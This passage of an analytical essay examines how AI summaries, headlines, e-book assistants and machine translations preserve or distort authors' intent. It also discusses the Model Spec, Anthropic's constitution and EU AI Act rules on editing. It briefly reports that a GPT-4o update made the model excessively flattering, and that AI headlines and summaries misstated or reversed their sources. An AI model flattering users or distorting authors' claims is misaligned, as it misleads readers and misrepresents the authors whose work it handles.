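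With famous books, models can also draw on what they learned in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared models' summaries of 25 well-known books written from the full text with ones written from memory. Those based on the text usually won, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Divine Comedy* the ones from memory often did better. The judge was also a model, which is a weakness of the study. When Subbiah and colleagues tried Claude as a judge, it gave 85% of summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. Still, a summary of *Hamlet* from memory presumably draws on critics and study guides. These may explain subtext that a model misses in the play itself, but a first novel has no study guides to draw on.

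### The ACM puts abstracts behind a tab

Most research papers already come with a summary by their authors, the abstract. In late 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading publisher of computer science research, added AI summaries to the article pages of its Digital Library. The summaries appeared by default, and readers had to select a tab to see the abstract, according to WS-DL (2026), a research group's blog about digital libraries.

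Authors complained about where the summaries were placed and about mistakes in them. DonaldPShimoda, a commenter on a technology forum, cites a warning from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that the summaries were often wrong, sometimes obviously but often subtly. According to the same comment, the ACM argued that the arrangement was a benefit, then reversed it after the protests. Abstracts now appear first, and readers can switch to the AI version. Nobody seems to have published a count of the errors, so it is hard to say how common they are.

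The ACM kept the summaries themselves. In March 2026 SciSummary announced in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* (Heckel, 2026) that it had become the default provider and was processing more than 300,000 papers. The announcement calls the summaries accurate. In the ACM's own magazine, Communications of the ACM, *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections* reports that Bloomberg News had to add disclaimers to several articles because their AI summaries contained errors.

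The ACM Digital Library's AI summaries run to 400 words on article pages and 100 words in search results, according to *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, a guide from Library of the UL, a university library. Many abstracts are shorter than 400 words, so the long version doesn't save much time. The short version may still be the first account of a paper that someone sees, even though article pages again show the abstract first.

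An abstract is also where authors decide what to emphasize and how firmly to state it. A summary of a long report with no abstract gives readers something they didn't have, but the ACM's summaries competed with accounts the authors had already approved.

### Google's four-word headlines

Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so a headline may reflect an editor's intentions more than a reporter's. In late 2025 Google began replacing publishers' headlines in Discover, the personalized feed in its smartphone app, with very short AI-written ones. A story about players of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* became "BG3 players exploit children". Another publisher had reported that one AMD graphics card outsold Nvidia's whole RTX 50 series at a German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", according to The Decoder. The Decoder adds that clickbait is against Google's own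 rules for Discover.

The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* reported that Google called this "a small UI experiment" that changed "the placement of existing headlines" to make topics easier to digest. That explanation doesn't fit the examples, where the wording changed too. The Verge thought Google would probably drop the idea if enough people objected, but Google reclassified it as a feature about a month later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*.

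The worst known error came after that change, when Discover promoted a PCMag article under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite. Google says that such lines are only titles for "trending topics", but Columbia Journalism Review points out that they look like headlines and often link to a single story. Readers who see a topic title above a single PCMag link will naturally attribute it to PCMag, whereas they wouldn't attribute a title above five articles from different publishers to any one of them.

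The label in the original test did little to prevent this. Readers saw it only after clicking "See more", and it said that content was "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes". MobileSyrup (2025) noted that the label didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both.

In 2026 Google confirmed that it was also testing AI headlines in ordinary search results, and called the test "small and narrow". Search Engine Journal noted that Google had said something similar about Discover. Google has since expanded its plans for Discover. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) described October job listings for teams that generate and recommend AI content. Later that month, Southern reported that some readers of Discover's AI summaries could not click through to the sources. Google's Rajan Patel called this a bug in an experiment that the company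 had turned off.

*Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal roadmap that goes further, with a feed that could tell people about events even when nobody has written about them. Such items couldn't misrepresent a reporter's work, but they would also lack a reporter's fact-checking.

### Assistants built into e-books

In December 2025 Amazon introduced Ask this Book on some Kindle devices and in its iOS app. Readers can highlight a passage or type a question, and an AI model explains the passage or answers the question from the book's text. TechRadar's *You can now use the AI-powered ‘Ask this book’ feature* reports that the feature has since reached the latest Kindles, though Amazon may have left out some models and regions. Amazon also offers Recaps of earlier books in a series. Smith (2026) reports in *Your Kindle Just Got A Cool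 New Feature In June 2026* that Amazon added Story So Far that month for readers who have lost track of the plot.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected that Amazon launched its Ask this Book feature without permission from authors or publishers and gave them no way to opt out. It argues that the feature turns a book into something like an annotated edition, a new format that needs its own license. It also fears that Amazon will take over a market where authors could have sold such licenses. Writer Beware (2025), a blog that warns authors about publishing practices, complained that features like this "sneak in under the radar".

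Amazon told the Guild that the feature is "a natural language expansion of the search functionality" in Kindle apps and needs no license. The company said it uses the book's content only as a prompt and doesn't retain it or train the model on it. It added that readers have long looked up such questions online, and that answers inside the book avoid spoilers and help people keep reading.

The comparison with search works for a question like "Where did this character first appear?", because the answer points to the author's own sentences. It works less well for "Why did she leave him?", where the model has to supply an interpretation. An author may have left that question open on purpose, or used a narrator who lies about it. The Guild's objection is mainly about permission and payment, so resolving it wouldn't prevent a licensed assistant from giving a misleading answer. Nobody seems to have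 published a test of how well these assistants handle such questions.

Sinai.ai, a rival platform still in testing in July 2026, says it uses only public-domain books and titles that authors, publishers or estates have approved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI tools transform the way readers experience books* (2026). That gives authors a chance to refuse, which Amazon's feature did not.

### Readers who would otherwise read nothing

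Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, has a similar feature that it says could make books "more accessible and appetizing to a broader range of listeners", according to Ammon News' *New AI tools let readers talk to books* (2026). Accessibility is also the best argument for AI summaries. Most people will never open a medical journal, and many of those who do won't understand the statistics. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can make complex findings easier to follow, and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. A patient who would otherwise hear nothing about a trial may well be better off with a somewhat overconfident summary, especially if she discusses it with her doctor.

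However, the benefit depends on the type of error. Someone who saw the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" and scrolled on was worse off than someone who saw nothing. Overgeneralization is harder to assess because readers can't easily notice it. Peters told Live Science that overgeneralization "can seem benign, or even helpful, until you realize it's changed the meaning".

Who sees the summary also matters. When the ACM put AI summaries first, it showed them to researchers who had opened the page to read the abstract and gained little from a less reliable substitute. People who wanted a simpler account could have found it just as easily behind a tab. Ask this Book mostly reaches people who have the book open, so the argument about non-readers applies mainly to those who would otherwise give up partway through.

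## Machine translation of literary and other works

Most readers of a translated book don't know the author's language, so they can't check the translation against the source, as readers of a summary usually can. They have to trust that they are getting the author's book, even though the translator has replaced nearly every word. Since a faithful translation can't keep the words, translators have long argued about what it must keep.

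The American linguist Eugene Nida, who advised Bible translators, argued that no translation can be exact. In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he quotes Constance West's comparison of translation to a debt, which the translator must repay "not with the same money, but the same sum". But when a sentence contains both a fact and a pun, the new language may have no sentence that contains both.

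### What a translator should keep

In *On the Different Methods of Translating* (1813), the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher wrote that translators can move the reader towards the writer or the writer towards the reader. In the first case, a German reading a Roman author keeps noticing that the author thought in Latin. In the second, the translator has the Roman write as he would have if he had been German. Schleiermacher also held that people's thinking is a product of their language. If so, it is hard to know what the Roman would have written as a German, because he might not have had the same things to say.

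Schleiermacher distinguished translation from imitation. An imitator writes a new work that affects its readers much as the original affected its own readers. To do this, the imitator sacrifices "the identity of the work." A century and a half later, Nida gave translators nearly the same aim, which he called dynamic equivalence. He contrasted it with formal equivalence, which matches the form and content of the source as closely as possible.

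Nida's best-known example is a line in which St Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient greetings. J. B. Phillips's English New Testament has "a hearty handshake all around". The handshake probably has the effect Paul wanted, but it gives the impression that early Christians shook hands. Each version keeps only part of what Paul intended. The translation theorist Peter Newmark thought that Nida's approach favoured readers over the author. According to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), he wanted translators to stay closer to expressive texts even if some readers failed to understand the result.

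The German scholar Hans Vermeer thought that how to translate a text depends on what the translation is for. He called this purpose the skopos, from the Greek for "aim", in an essay reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012). The closest possible imitation of the source is one legitimate purpose among several, so no text has a single best translation. Vermeer wanted clients to state the purpose when they commission a translation. Many people leave it out when they use a chatbot, and write only "Translate this into Spanish".

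One problem with Vermeer's standard is that the client may want something the author doesn't. A publisher could commission a shorter, livelier version of a slow novel, and a translator who delivered it would have fully served the client's purpose.

In *The Translator's Invisibility*, the American translator Lawrence Venuti criticizes reviewers and publishers for judging translations by their fluency. He collects decades of English-language reviews that praise fluent translations, such as one that "breezes right along". He argues that fluent prose makes readers feel in direct contact with the author's intention, although they are reading the translator's choices.

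An essay by Philip Lewis in Venuti's anthology gives examples of what a fluent translation can lose. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida began four consecutive clauses with *seul* ("only"), but the English version has an equivalent for just two. Derrida also punned on *tour*, which can mean a turn or a trick, and the translator replaced it with "metaphor". The translator, a human, explained in his introduction that he preferred natural English. His changes are much like the tidying that removed the irony from Antony's speech.

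### Kundera and *The Joke*

The Czech novelist Milan Kundera fought his translators harder than most authors do. His first novel, *The Joke*, came out in Prague in 1967, and a London publisher issued an English version two years later. *The Unbearable Torment of Translation* (Margala, 2010) quotes his account of opening the translation and not recognizing his book. The English version changed the number of chapters, rearranged their parts and left out most of the reflections on music.

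Kundera protested in the Times Literary Supplement. The New York Review of Books reported that he saw a "mysterious kinship" between a London bookseller and the Moscow officials who had made similar changes to a play of his. The publisher then issued a corrected edition. Kuhiwczak notes in *Translation as appropriation* (1990) that English-speaking critics had found little fault with the condensed version. A critic who had only the English text could not have known that the chapters on music were missing.

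The French translation had the opposite fault. Kundera examined it closely in 1979 and concluded that the book was "not translated at all, but rewritten". The translator had improved and often expanded his sentences and, by Kundera's count, added hundreds of metaphors, all of them clichés. Chatbots do something similar when people ask them to improve a story.

In 1982 Michael Henry Heim produced a new English translation, which Kundera at first called valid and authentic, though he later admitted he hadn't read it. He then rejected it in a foreword that Kirkus Reviews called "a literary tantrum". He described it as "translation-adaptation", meaning that Heim had adapted the book to the taste of his own time and country. Kundera made a fifth English version by writing word-for-word translations onto enlarged photocopies of Heim's. He kept some of the earlier translators' solutions, but the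 edition names no translator.

The American academic Allison Stanger read this "definitive" 1992 version alongside the Czech original and found over fifty passages missing. *In Search of The Joke*, her open letter to Kundera, sorts the cuts into three groups. Some passages were hard to put into English, such as one on the familiar and polite Czech words for "you". Kundera seems to have cut others for style. The rest concerned Czech history, including a character's memory of playing music for the Red Army in 1945 and believing that a Slavic era had begun. The English edition doesn't mention these cuts, and ends with the note "completed December 5, 1965". Kundera meanwhile let a Czech publisher reprint the uncut 1967 text.

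Stanger asks which text people should read if they want the novel as its author intended it. He approved both the Czech and English editions, so there may be no single answer. She grants that he had the right to revise his own book, but suspects that he was adjusting it for a foreign market, which is what he had accused the London publisher of doing. He even shortened the same section on folk music, so his complaint about the 1969 edition can't have been simply that it was shorter. That edition was wrong because other people had decided on the cuts and published the result as his.

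A model asked to translate the 1967 text faithfully would restore everything Kundera later removed for English readers. It should do so unless told otherwise, because nothing in the Czech text shows which passages he would give up. Kundera also had the advantage of reading French and English well enough to notice what was wrong with the translations. If a faulty translation appeared in Britain today, he would have to rely mainly on his contract, since the right of integrity there does not cover translations, though it may cover cuts.

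### AI and professional translators compared

In the most thorough recent comparison, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 ordinary readers who read at least a book a month, mostly in English. The study used the openings of 15 new novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. Each reader compared two published English translations with AI versions, reading about 30 pages of each without knowing which was which. A day later, they reread the text in side-by-side passages of about 300 words and marked good and poor phrases.

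Two models produced the AI versions in several steps. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote guidelines on each book's tone and terminology. GPT-5.4 then translated the text in pieces, and both models reviewed each piece for accuracy and style. Pieces that failed went back for revision, and a final review checked the whole excerpt for consistency.

| Measure | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
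| Preferred after reading the whole excerpt | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred in side-by-side passages | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Words marked as good, per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Words marked as poor, per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |
| Passages with at least 100 poor words per 1,000 | 11.9% | 41.7% |

When readers compared whole excerpts, their preference for the human translations could be due to chance, but their preference in the shorter passages was statistically significant. Results also depended heavily on the book, as readers chose the AI version in 4% of the passages from one novel and 88% from another. Each book had two readers, who preferred the same translation of the whole excerpt for only six of the 15 books.

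Awkward sentence structure was the most common complaint about the AI versions, and over-literal wording was another. In a Polish novel, the AI wrote that a man's "legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The published translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to". "Refuse obedience" looks like a word-for-word copy of an ordinary Polish expression for legs giving way, so the AI probably made a plain phrase strange. In a French novel, the AI kept the Latin tag *manu militari*, which is fairly common in French but sounds scholarly in English. The human translator wrote "roughly shoved by a man in uniform".

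Readers sometimes preferred the AI's choice of words, such as "bento containers" over the human translator's "plastic containers", which leaves out a Japanese detail that English readers can easily understand. Here the AI kept the detail from the original, while the professional adapted the text for English readers.

Readers correctly identified the AI-translated excerpt in only 17 of 30 comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have preferred a version because they believed a person translated it, or assumed that the better version must be the human one.

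The readers judged the English prose without seeing the source, which is the biggest limitation of these results for the question of authorial intent. That is close to the standard Venuti criticized. Readers could prefer a professional translation that smoothed out a deliberately difficult author to an AI translation that kept the difficulty. The study is good evidence about how the translations read, but it can't establish which were more faithful.

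The AI did much worse in a small test of translation into other languages. Five native speakers read two novels in Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese, and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. Where the Polish translator used the ordinary word for "obituary", the AI used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". It also had a Japanese character refer to herself in the third person, which is normal in Japanese but can sound childish in other languages. Some of the five readers were researchers or volunteers, and Ferstler and colleagues call the result exploratory. Even so, a test of translation into English is probably a poor guide to how well AI translates a novel from English into Polish.

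### Automatic scores

Researchers and companies often score translations with software because bilingual people with literary judgement are scarce and expensive. Ferstler and colleagues tried three common scoring methods on the same passages, and the AI translations scored higher on all three. They compared the scores with readers' choices using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The values ranged from −0.075 to −0.318, so choosing the higher-scoring translation would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

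One of those scores was likely to favour the AI translations because the AI translators had used a modified version of the same scoring method, LiTransProQA, to decide which pieces to revise. In LiTransProQA, a model answers questions about a translation's quality. The AI translations scored 0.996 out of 1 and the professionals' scored 0.920. But the other two methods, which were not used to produce the translations, also rated the AI translations higher.

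A preference for literal wording may be part of the reason. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites research in which scoring software favored literal translations of idioms, a preference that would reward "refuse obedience". It also cites a review of studies that scored literary translations by how many words or phrases they share with a reference translation. Seven of those studies also asked experts or readers, and only one found that the scores broadly agreed with their judgments.

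Some results are more favourable to automatic scoring. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports that a judge based on GPT-4 did very well on book excerpts that people had rated, though an open-source judge did little better than chance. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with experts' judgements of AI translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. On a text where the translations ranged from good to terrible, one score had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' judgements. Where all the translations were good, the scores were no help in distinguishing them. Software may therefore help a publisher detect a terrible translation but be of little use in choosing between two competent translations of a novel.

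*Better Literary Translation* (2026) tested four AI judges against one another instead of against people. Their rankings agreed moderately, with a tau between 0.36 and 0.62, and the researchers took this to confirm that the judges detected real differences in quality. But the judges could also agree because they share a bias. None of these tests settles whether the scores match the judgement of professional literary translators, who might object to things that ordinary readers and students wouldn't notice.

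### Kindle Translate and what an author can check

Amazon launched Kindle Translate in November 2025 for authors who publish their own e-books. The service first translated between English and Spanish and from German to English, according to PPC Land's *Amazon launches Kindle Translate for independent authors*. Amazon (2025) updated its announcement in June 2026 to add French, Italian and Portuguese, and reported that thousands of authors had used the free service. Amazon labels the translations in its store, although the EU's rules on marking AI output exempt AI translation.

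Traditional publishers are also interested. Ferstler and colleagues mention AI-assisted translation at the largest Dutch trade publisher and at Shogakukan in Japan, which released an app for American and Canadian readers. Tauno Vahter, the editor-in-chief of an Estonian publishing house, said in September that AI had entered book translation (Daily Baltic, *AI is making inroads into book translation and illustration*, 2026).

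Amazon says that it automatically evaluates each translation for accuracy and quality, and that customers rate the translated books above four stars on average. Neither is very reassuring, because automatic scores have done badly on literary work, and customers' ratings also reflect the plot and characters. Most customers also haven't read the original. Authors can preview a translation or have Amazon publish it automatically.

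An author who can't read the language can still use a preview to check whether all the chapters are there, whether any paragraphs are suspiciously short, and whether names stay the same throughout. These checks would have caught much of what the London publisher did to Kundera's text.

She could also ask another model to translate the text back into her own language. This should expose missing sentences and reversed claims, but it is much worse at exposing bad style. If a Polish author had "his legs refuse obedience" translated back into Polish, she would probably get a normal Polish phrase and see nothing wrong. A good, free translation might come back less like her original than a clumsy, literal one would.

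Paying a native speaker to read a few passages works better for style. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, an average of 41.7% of passages in the AI versions had dense patches of poor wording. At that rate, the chance that five random passages include at least one with this problem is $1 - 0.583^5 \approx 0.93$. A sample of that size is enough to find out whether the prose has a problem, but not to find every bad page. The reader must also know the author's language to catch smooth sentences that have the wrong meaning.

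### Translators, authors and new readers

Authors may not get to check an AI translation before it reaches readers. Haruki Murakami's novel *Kaho* went on sale in Japan on 3 July 2026, and by 6 July somebody had posted a complete AI translation in Chinese online. 紫牛新闻's *AI成了第一位译者* (2026) found copies on sale for 1.78 yuan before any Chinese publisher had announced an edition. His previous novel had taken 18 months to appear in Chinese. A lawyer told the outlet that sharing such a translation, even for free, infringes the author's rights.

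Some Chinese readers praised the AI version for its speed and because they thought a direct AI translation would be closer to the author. They complained that human translators add their own tastes and opinions, a complaint Kundera would have sympathized with. But the AI versions of essays and stories also had a recognizable style, and a reader who doesn't know Japanese can't tell whether a sentence sounds like Murakami or like the model.

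Lei Yun, a Chinese book editor and translator, wrote in June that translators increasingly spend their time polishing AI drafts. She found these drafts fluent and almost free of grammatical errors, but without a voice or any sign that a translator had hesitated over a word. Another editor told 紫牛新闻 that AI would replace translators of social science sooner than translators of fiction, because readers have favourites among Murakami's Chinese translators. In the preface to the Chinese edition of a popular science book by Neil Shubin, the translator says that AI made the rough first version and that he acted more as a reviser.

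Literary translators also remain concerned about their livelihoods. At the Frankfurt Book Fair in October, researchers presented findings on the reasons for this concern and on how publishing professionals use AI, according to Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*. Income is a separate issue from faithfulness, but the two are connected because a translator who only has time to polish a draft is less likely to notice an ambiguity in the source and ask the author about it.

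For many self-published authors, however, the alternative to AI is no translation. Historically, fewer than 5% of the titles on Amazon.com have been available in more than one language. Diane C., an author quoted in Amazon's promotion of its service, says she can now offer "languages I couldn't afford to offer otherwise". The quotation is marketing, but her point about cost is surely right. Such an author may reasonably accept some clumsy sentences to reach readers in Spain or Brazil, provided she knows about them. A poet, or a novelist who cares as much about each word as Kundera did, might prefer no Spanish edition to a clumsy one.

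## Specifying what a rewrite must preserve

Writers disagree about what a translation has to keep, and a poet may refuse a clumsy Spanish edition that a novelist would accept. A translator or a model can't guess what a writer wants kept, so they have to be told. But most people who ask for an edit, a summary or a translation never list the features they care about.

Suppose a retired farmer writes this in a letter to a friend:

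> I was probably wrong to sell the farm, my brother says so weekly, and I would do it again.

A rewrite could damage seven features of her sentence:

| Feature | In the farm sentence |
|---|---|
| Claims | She sold the farm; this was probably wrong; her brother says so every week; she would sell again |
| Strength of claims | "Probably" softens the admission, and nothing softens "I would do it again" |
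| Stance | She stands by the sale while admitting that it was probably a mistake |
| Emphasis and order | The admission comes first, and her refusal to back down gets the last word |
| Voice | Short, plain clauses and a dry joke in "weekly" |
| Deliberate ambiguity | "Wrong" could mean unprofitable or unfair to the family, and she doesn't explain why she would repeat a mistake |
| Intended effect | Her friend smiles and stops asking about the farm |

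Strength and stance are closely related, but strength concerns a single statement, while stance is her position on the sale as a whole.

### Why "I regret selling the farm" fails

Suppose a woman writes that selling the farm was probably a mistake but that she would do it again. "I regret selling the farm" fails as a summary, even though it is short, fluent and on the right subject, because it drops "probably" and adds regret, which she never mentions. People can think a decision was mistaken without being sorry about it. Most people who admit to a mistake do regret it, but regret is a bad guess about her because she says she would do it again.

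A reader could act on the error. For example, a cousin who read only the summary might offer to help her buy the farm back, which nobody would do after reading the whole sentence.

The summary "She thinks selling the farm was probably a mistake but would do it again" passes. It leaves out the brother and the joke, which a summary may do. It also changes her "and" to "but", which points out a contradiction she left for the reader to notice, though that is a small loss in a summary. But if the sentence came from an essay about her brother, leaving him out would be a serious mistake, so a summarizer can't choose the main claims from one sentence alone.

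### Five tasks and what each may change

| Feature | Proofreading | Line editing | Summarizing | Translating | Plain-language rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Keep | Keep | Keep the main ones, add none | Keep | Keep; may explain terms |
| Strength of claims | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Stance | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Emphasis and order | Keep | Keep; may reorder within a sentence | Keep emphasis; order may change | Keep, apart from word order | Keep emphasis; order may change |
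| Voice | Keep | Keep | May change | Keep as far as the language allows | May change |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Keep | Keep | Keep if it affects a main claim | Keep if possible, otherwise ask | Keep, or give both meanings |
| Intended effect | Keep | Keep | May weaken | Keep | Keep the practical effect |

A proofreader should return the farm sentence unchanged. A strict one might want a semicolon after "farm", but commas are normal between three short clauses, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

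Line editing improves the style and clarity of sentences without changing the argument. A careless line editor might produce "Although I may have been wrong to sell the farm, as my brother reminds me every week, I would do it again." This reads smoothly, but "may have been" is weaker than "probably". "Reminds" implies that the brother is right, whereas "says" leaves that open. "Although" also makes her admission secondary to her statement that she would do it again. Changing "weekly" to "every week" is harmless, but there is little reason to do it.

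In French, the first clause could become *J'ai sans doute eu tort de vendre la ferme*. *Sans doute* looks like "without doubt" but usually means "probably", so a word-for-word check would wrongly flag it as an overstatement. In Chinese and Japanese, the ordinary words for "brother" specify whether he is older or younger, so the translator has to add a fact that isn't in the source. It is best to ask her which he is, because weekly criticism from an older brother suggests a different family from weekly criticism from a younger one.

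Plain-language rewriting is for people who find the original hard to read. A rewrite such as "I sold the farm. That was probably a mistake. My brother tells me so every week. But I would sell it again" keeps all the claims but loses some of the humour. Simplifying the text doesn't require dropping "probably", which is already an easy word.

Strength and stance are the only features that all five tasks must preserve. They are also the ones that models changed in the experiments on debate positions and scientific abstracts.

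A rewrite that preserves six features and reverses the stance is a failure, however good it looks on average.

A requester can put such a specification into the instruction. For proofreading, it might be: "Correct spelling, grammar and punctuation only. Keep every 'probably', 'may' and 'some'. List anything else you would change, but don't change it." This is more specific than asking a model to keep the author's voice, a request that removed only about a third of the stylistic change in van Nuenen's experiment. The stricter wording may not work much better, but it gives the author a list to check the result against.

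### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic give their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, has a rule for requests to transform a text, such as by translating or reformatting it. The model should leave alone everything that the user or developer didn't ask it to change. (A developer is a person or company that builds a product on OpenAI's models.)

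In one example, someone asks a model to add type labels, which state what kind of data each part of a program handles, to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug: it starts comparing from zero, so it returns zero when every number is positive. The model should add the labels and leave the bug. In a chat, it should also point the bug out, much as a copy editor writes a query in the margin. When another program will use the output directly, the model should make no comment.

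The quoted rule is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since updated the document twice, most recently in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule.

A grammar fix that reversed a comparison, like the one in the student's essay on self-driving cars, would clearly break this rule. The rule is less helpful when someone asks a model to "improve" an essay, because that could mean changing almost anything. The exception for automated use also removes the warning where it may matter most. A platform that summarizes posts automatically usually needs only the summary, so nobody sees a note that the post was ambiguous.

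A larger gap concerns authors who didn't request the rewrite. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, which the model ranks by authority when they conflict. It doesn't list the author of a pasted text. If the farmer's cousin asked for a version of the farmer's letter that expresses regret about the sale, the transformation rule would allow it because the cousin asked for the change. OpenAI also tells models not to mislead third parties by default, but an explicit instruction can override this. The company's separate usage policies may still forbid the cousin to deceive people with the result.

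Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude would be reading the request too liberally if it altered the substance. The constitution also says Claude should consider the interests of people it isn't working for. They could plausibly include an author whose work someone else has pasted in, though the constitution gives no rule for that case.

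These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Guo and Wolfe (2026), announcing OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*, call the document a "north star".

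### When human editors query

Professional editors already have guidelines for when to change a text and when to ask. Editors Canada, a national association, tells proofreaders in its *Professional Editorial Standards* to query inconsistencies unless they have authority to correct them, and to make stylistic edits only if authorized. According to *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers use, a good editor leaves unusual figures of speech alone and knows when to make a change and when only to suggest it. If a book needs heavy rewriting, the editor should consult the author first and may offer an edited sample.

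These standards are close to OpenAI's rule for chats, but an editor normally deals with the author or a publisher who can reach her, while a model deals with whoever is typing. When the requester isn't the author, a good query is one the requester can pass on to the author, such as "Does she mean that the sale lost money, or that it was unfair to her brother?"

### Where the European Commission draws the line

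The EU's AI Act also has to distinguish editing from rewriting, but its aim is to help people recognize AI content. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. The exceptions include AI that assists with "standard editing" and AI that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, dated 20 July 2026, define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, including small fixes to grammar, readability and format. Editing goes beyond this when it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

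The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transitional period until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before that date. Output from before 2 August does not need to be marked. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The Commission's examples of exempt changes include correcting grammar, minor polishing, translating text and converting black-and-white images or video to colour. Its examples of changes that need a mark include summaries, and rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

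These examples don't fit the general test well. A translation can hardly avoid affecting style, as Kundera's complaints and the man whose "legs refuse obedience" show. The summary of the farm sentence that passed preserves its meaning and most of its intent, but it needs a mark because it is a summary. A French translation that had the farmer regret the sale would fall in an exempt category. The Commission asks for case-by-case assessment, so a translation that bad could lose its exemption. But a company whose system produces millions of translations can't examine each one, and will probably treat them all as exempt.

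The Commission wants a mark on extreme changes of colour and contrast that alter a work's meaning or intent. Ebert objected to the colorizing of *Casablanca* for much the same reason, and in 1988 the US Congress required a label for colorizing.

The wording on rewriting is also inconsistent. The general test uses "or", so a change of style alone takes an edit outside the exception. The example uses "and", which suggests that an edit needs a mark only if it changes style, structure and meaning together. Changing "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" changes the style but barely changes the meaning. A whole story edited this way may no longer sound like its author, even if some would call each change minor polishing.

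The best defence of the Commission's line is that Article 50 targets deception about where content came from. A translated article still expresses what its human author wrote, while a summary is a new text. Fixed categories are also much easier to apply than a judgement about style. This defence works fairly well for translation but less well for colorizing, since the software invents the colours just as it composes the sentences of a summary.

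Article 50(4) treats translation differently. Organizations must visibly label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission lists a human-reviewed AI translation of an article as an example of this exception, which implies that AI translations count as AI-manipulated text. An unreviewed AI translation of a news story therefore seems to need a visible label but no hidden mark. This result is odd, but the two rules are legally compatible because the exception for minor changes belongs only to Article 50(2).

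Human review under the Act doesn't necessarily protect the author either. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. But nobody has to ask the author. If a doctor wrote only that a drug "may help some patients", a medical reviewer could decide that it does help patients and approve that claim under the doctor's name. The portal could then publish it without a label.

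The Commission's line may work reasonably well for its purpose of exposing AI content, but it is an unreliable test of faithfulness because it exempts some serious distortions and requires marks on summaries that an author would approve.

### When author, requester and reader disagree

A workable rule has to depend on who asked for the change and whose name the result carries:

| Situation | Who decides | Limit |
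|---|---|---|
| Authors change their own text | The author, on everything | The tool should point out changes the author didn't request |
| Someone else changes it and keeps the author's name on it | The requester on length, format and audience; the author on claims, strength and stance | If the author doesn't answer, these stay as they are |
| Someone else publishes a new text under their own name | The requester | The text can't attribute new claims to the author |
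| A reader wants a private version | The reader | The reader should keep a note that the text is altered |

Authors may change their minds, so the farmer can turn her sentence into an apology if she wants peace with her brother. But an author's wishes don't settle every question. If a scientist asks a model to delete the caveats from his own paper, the result will follow his wishes but be unfair to his readers, so the model should tell him how the deletion changes the claim.

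A contract that lets a publisher change whatever it likes doesn't make a sentence the author's opinion. The second row will annoy publishers with such contracts, but a publisher that wants a stronger claim can publish it in an editorial under its own name.

Readers often want fewer qualifications than authors do. A useful test for whether to cut something is whether someone who relied on the short version would act differently from someone who had read the full one. If a doctor writes that a treatment "may help some patients" and the short version says it "helps patients", a patient might stop looking for another treatment, so the qualification has to stay. A summary of a study can usually omit which software the researchers used for their statistics.

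The private version needs the least protection, and adding a note takes almost no effort. Edwards might have avoided his mistake if he had marked in his outline which sentences came from ChatGPT.

### Authors who can't answer

If the author is dead or doesn't reply, an editor can look at earlier versions, letters and other published work, or ask the estate. An estate may know the author's habits, but it also has financial interests and can't report a decision the author never made.

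When the evidence doesn't settle what the author intended, the safest course is the smallest change that serves the purpose. Old spelling can be hard for schoolchildren to read, so a publisher has a good reason to modernize it. But an ambiguous sentence isn't an error, and the author might have defended it if alive. The weakest justification for a change is a guess about what the author would want today, such as Turner's guess about directors who had worked in black and white.

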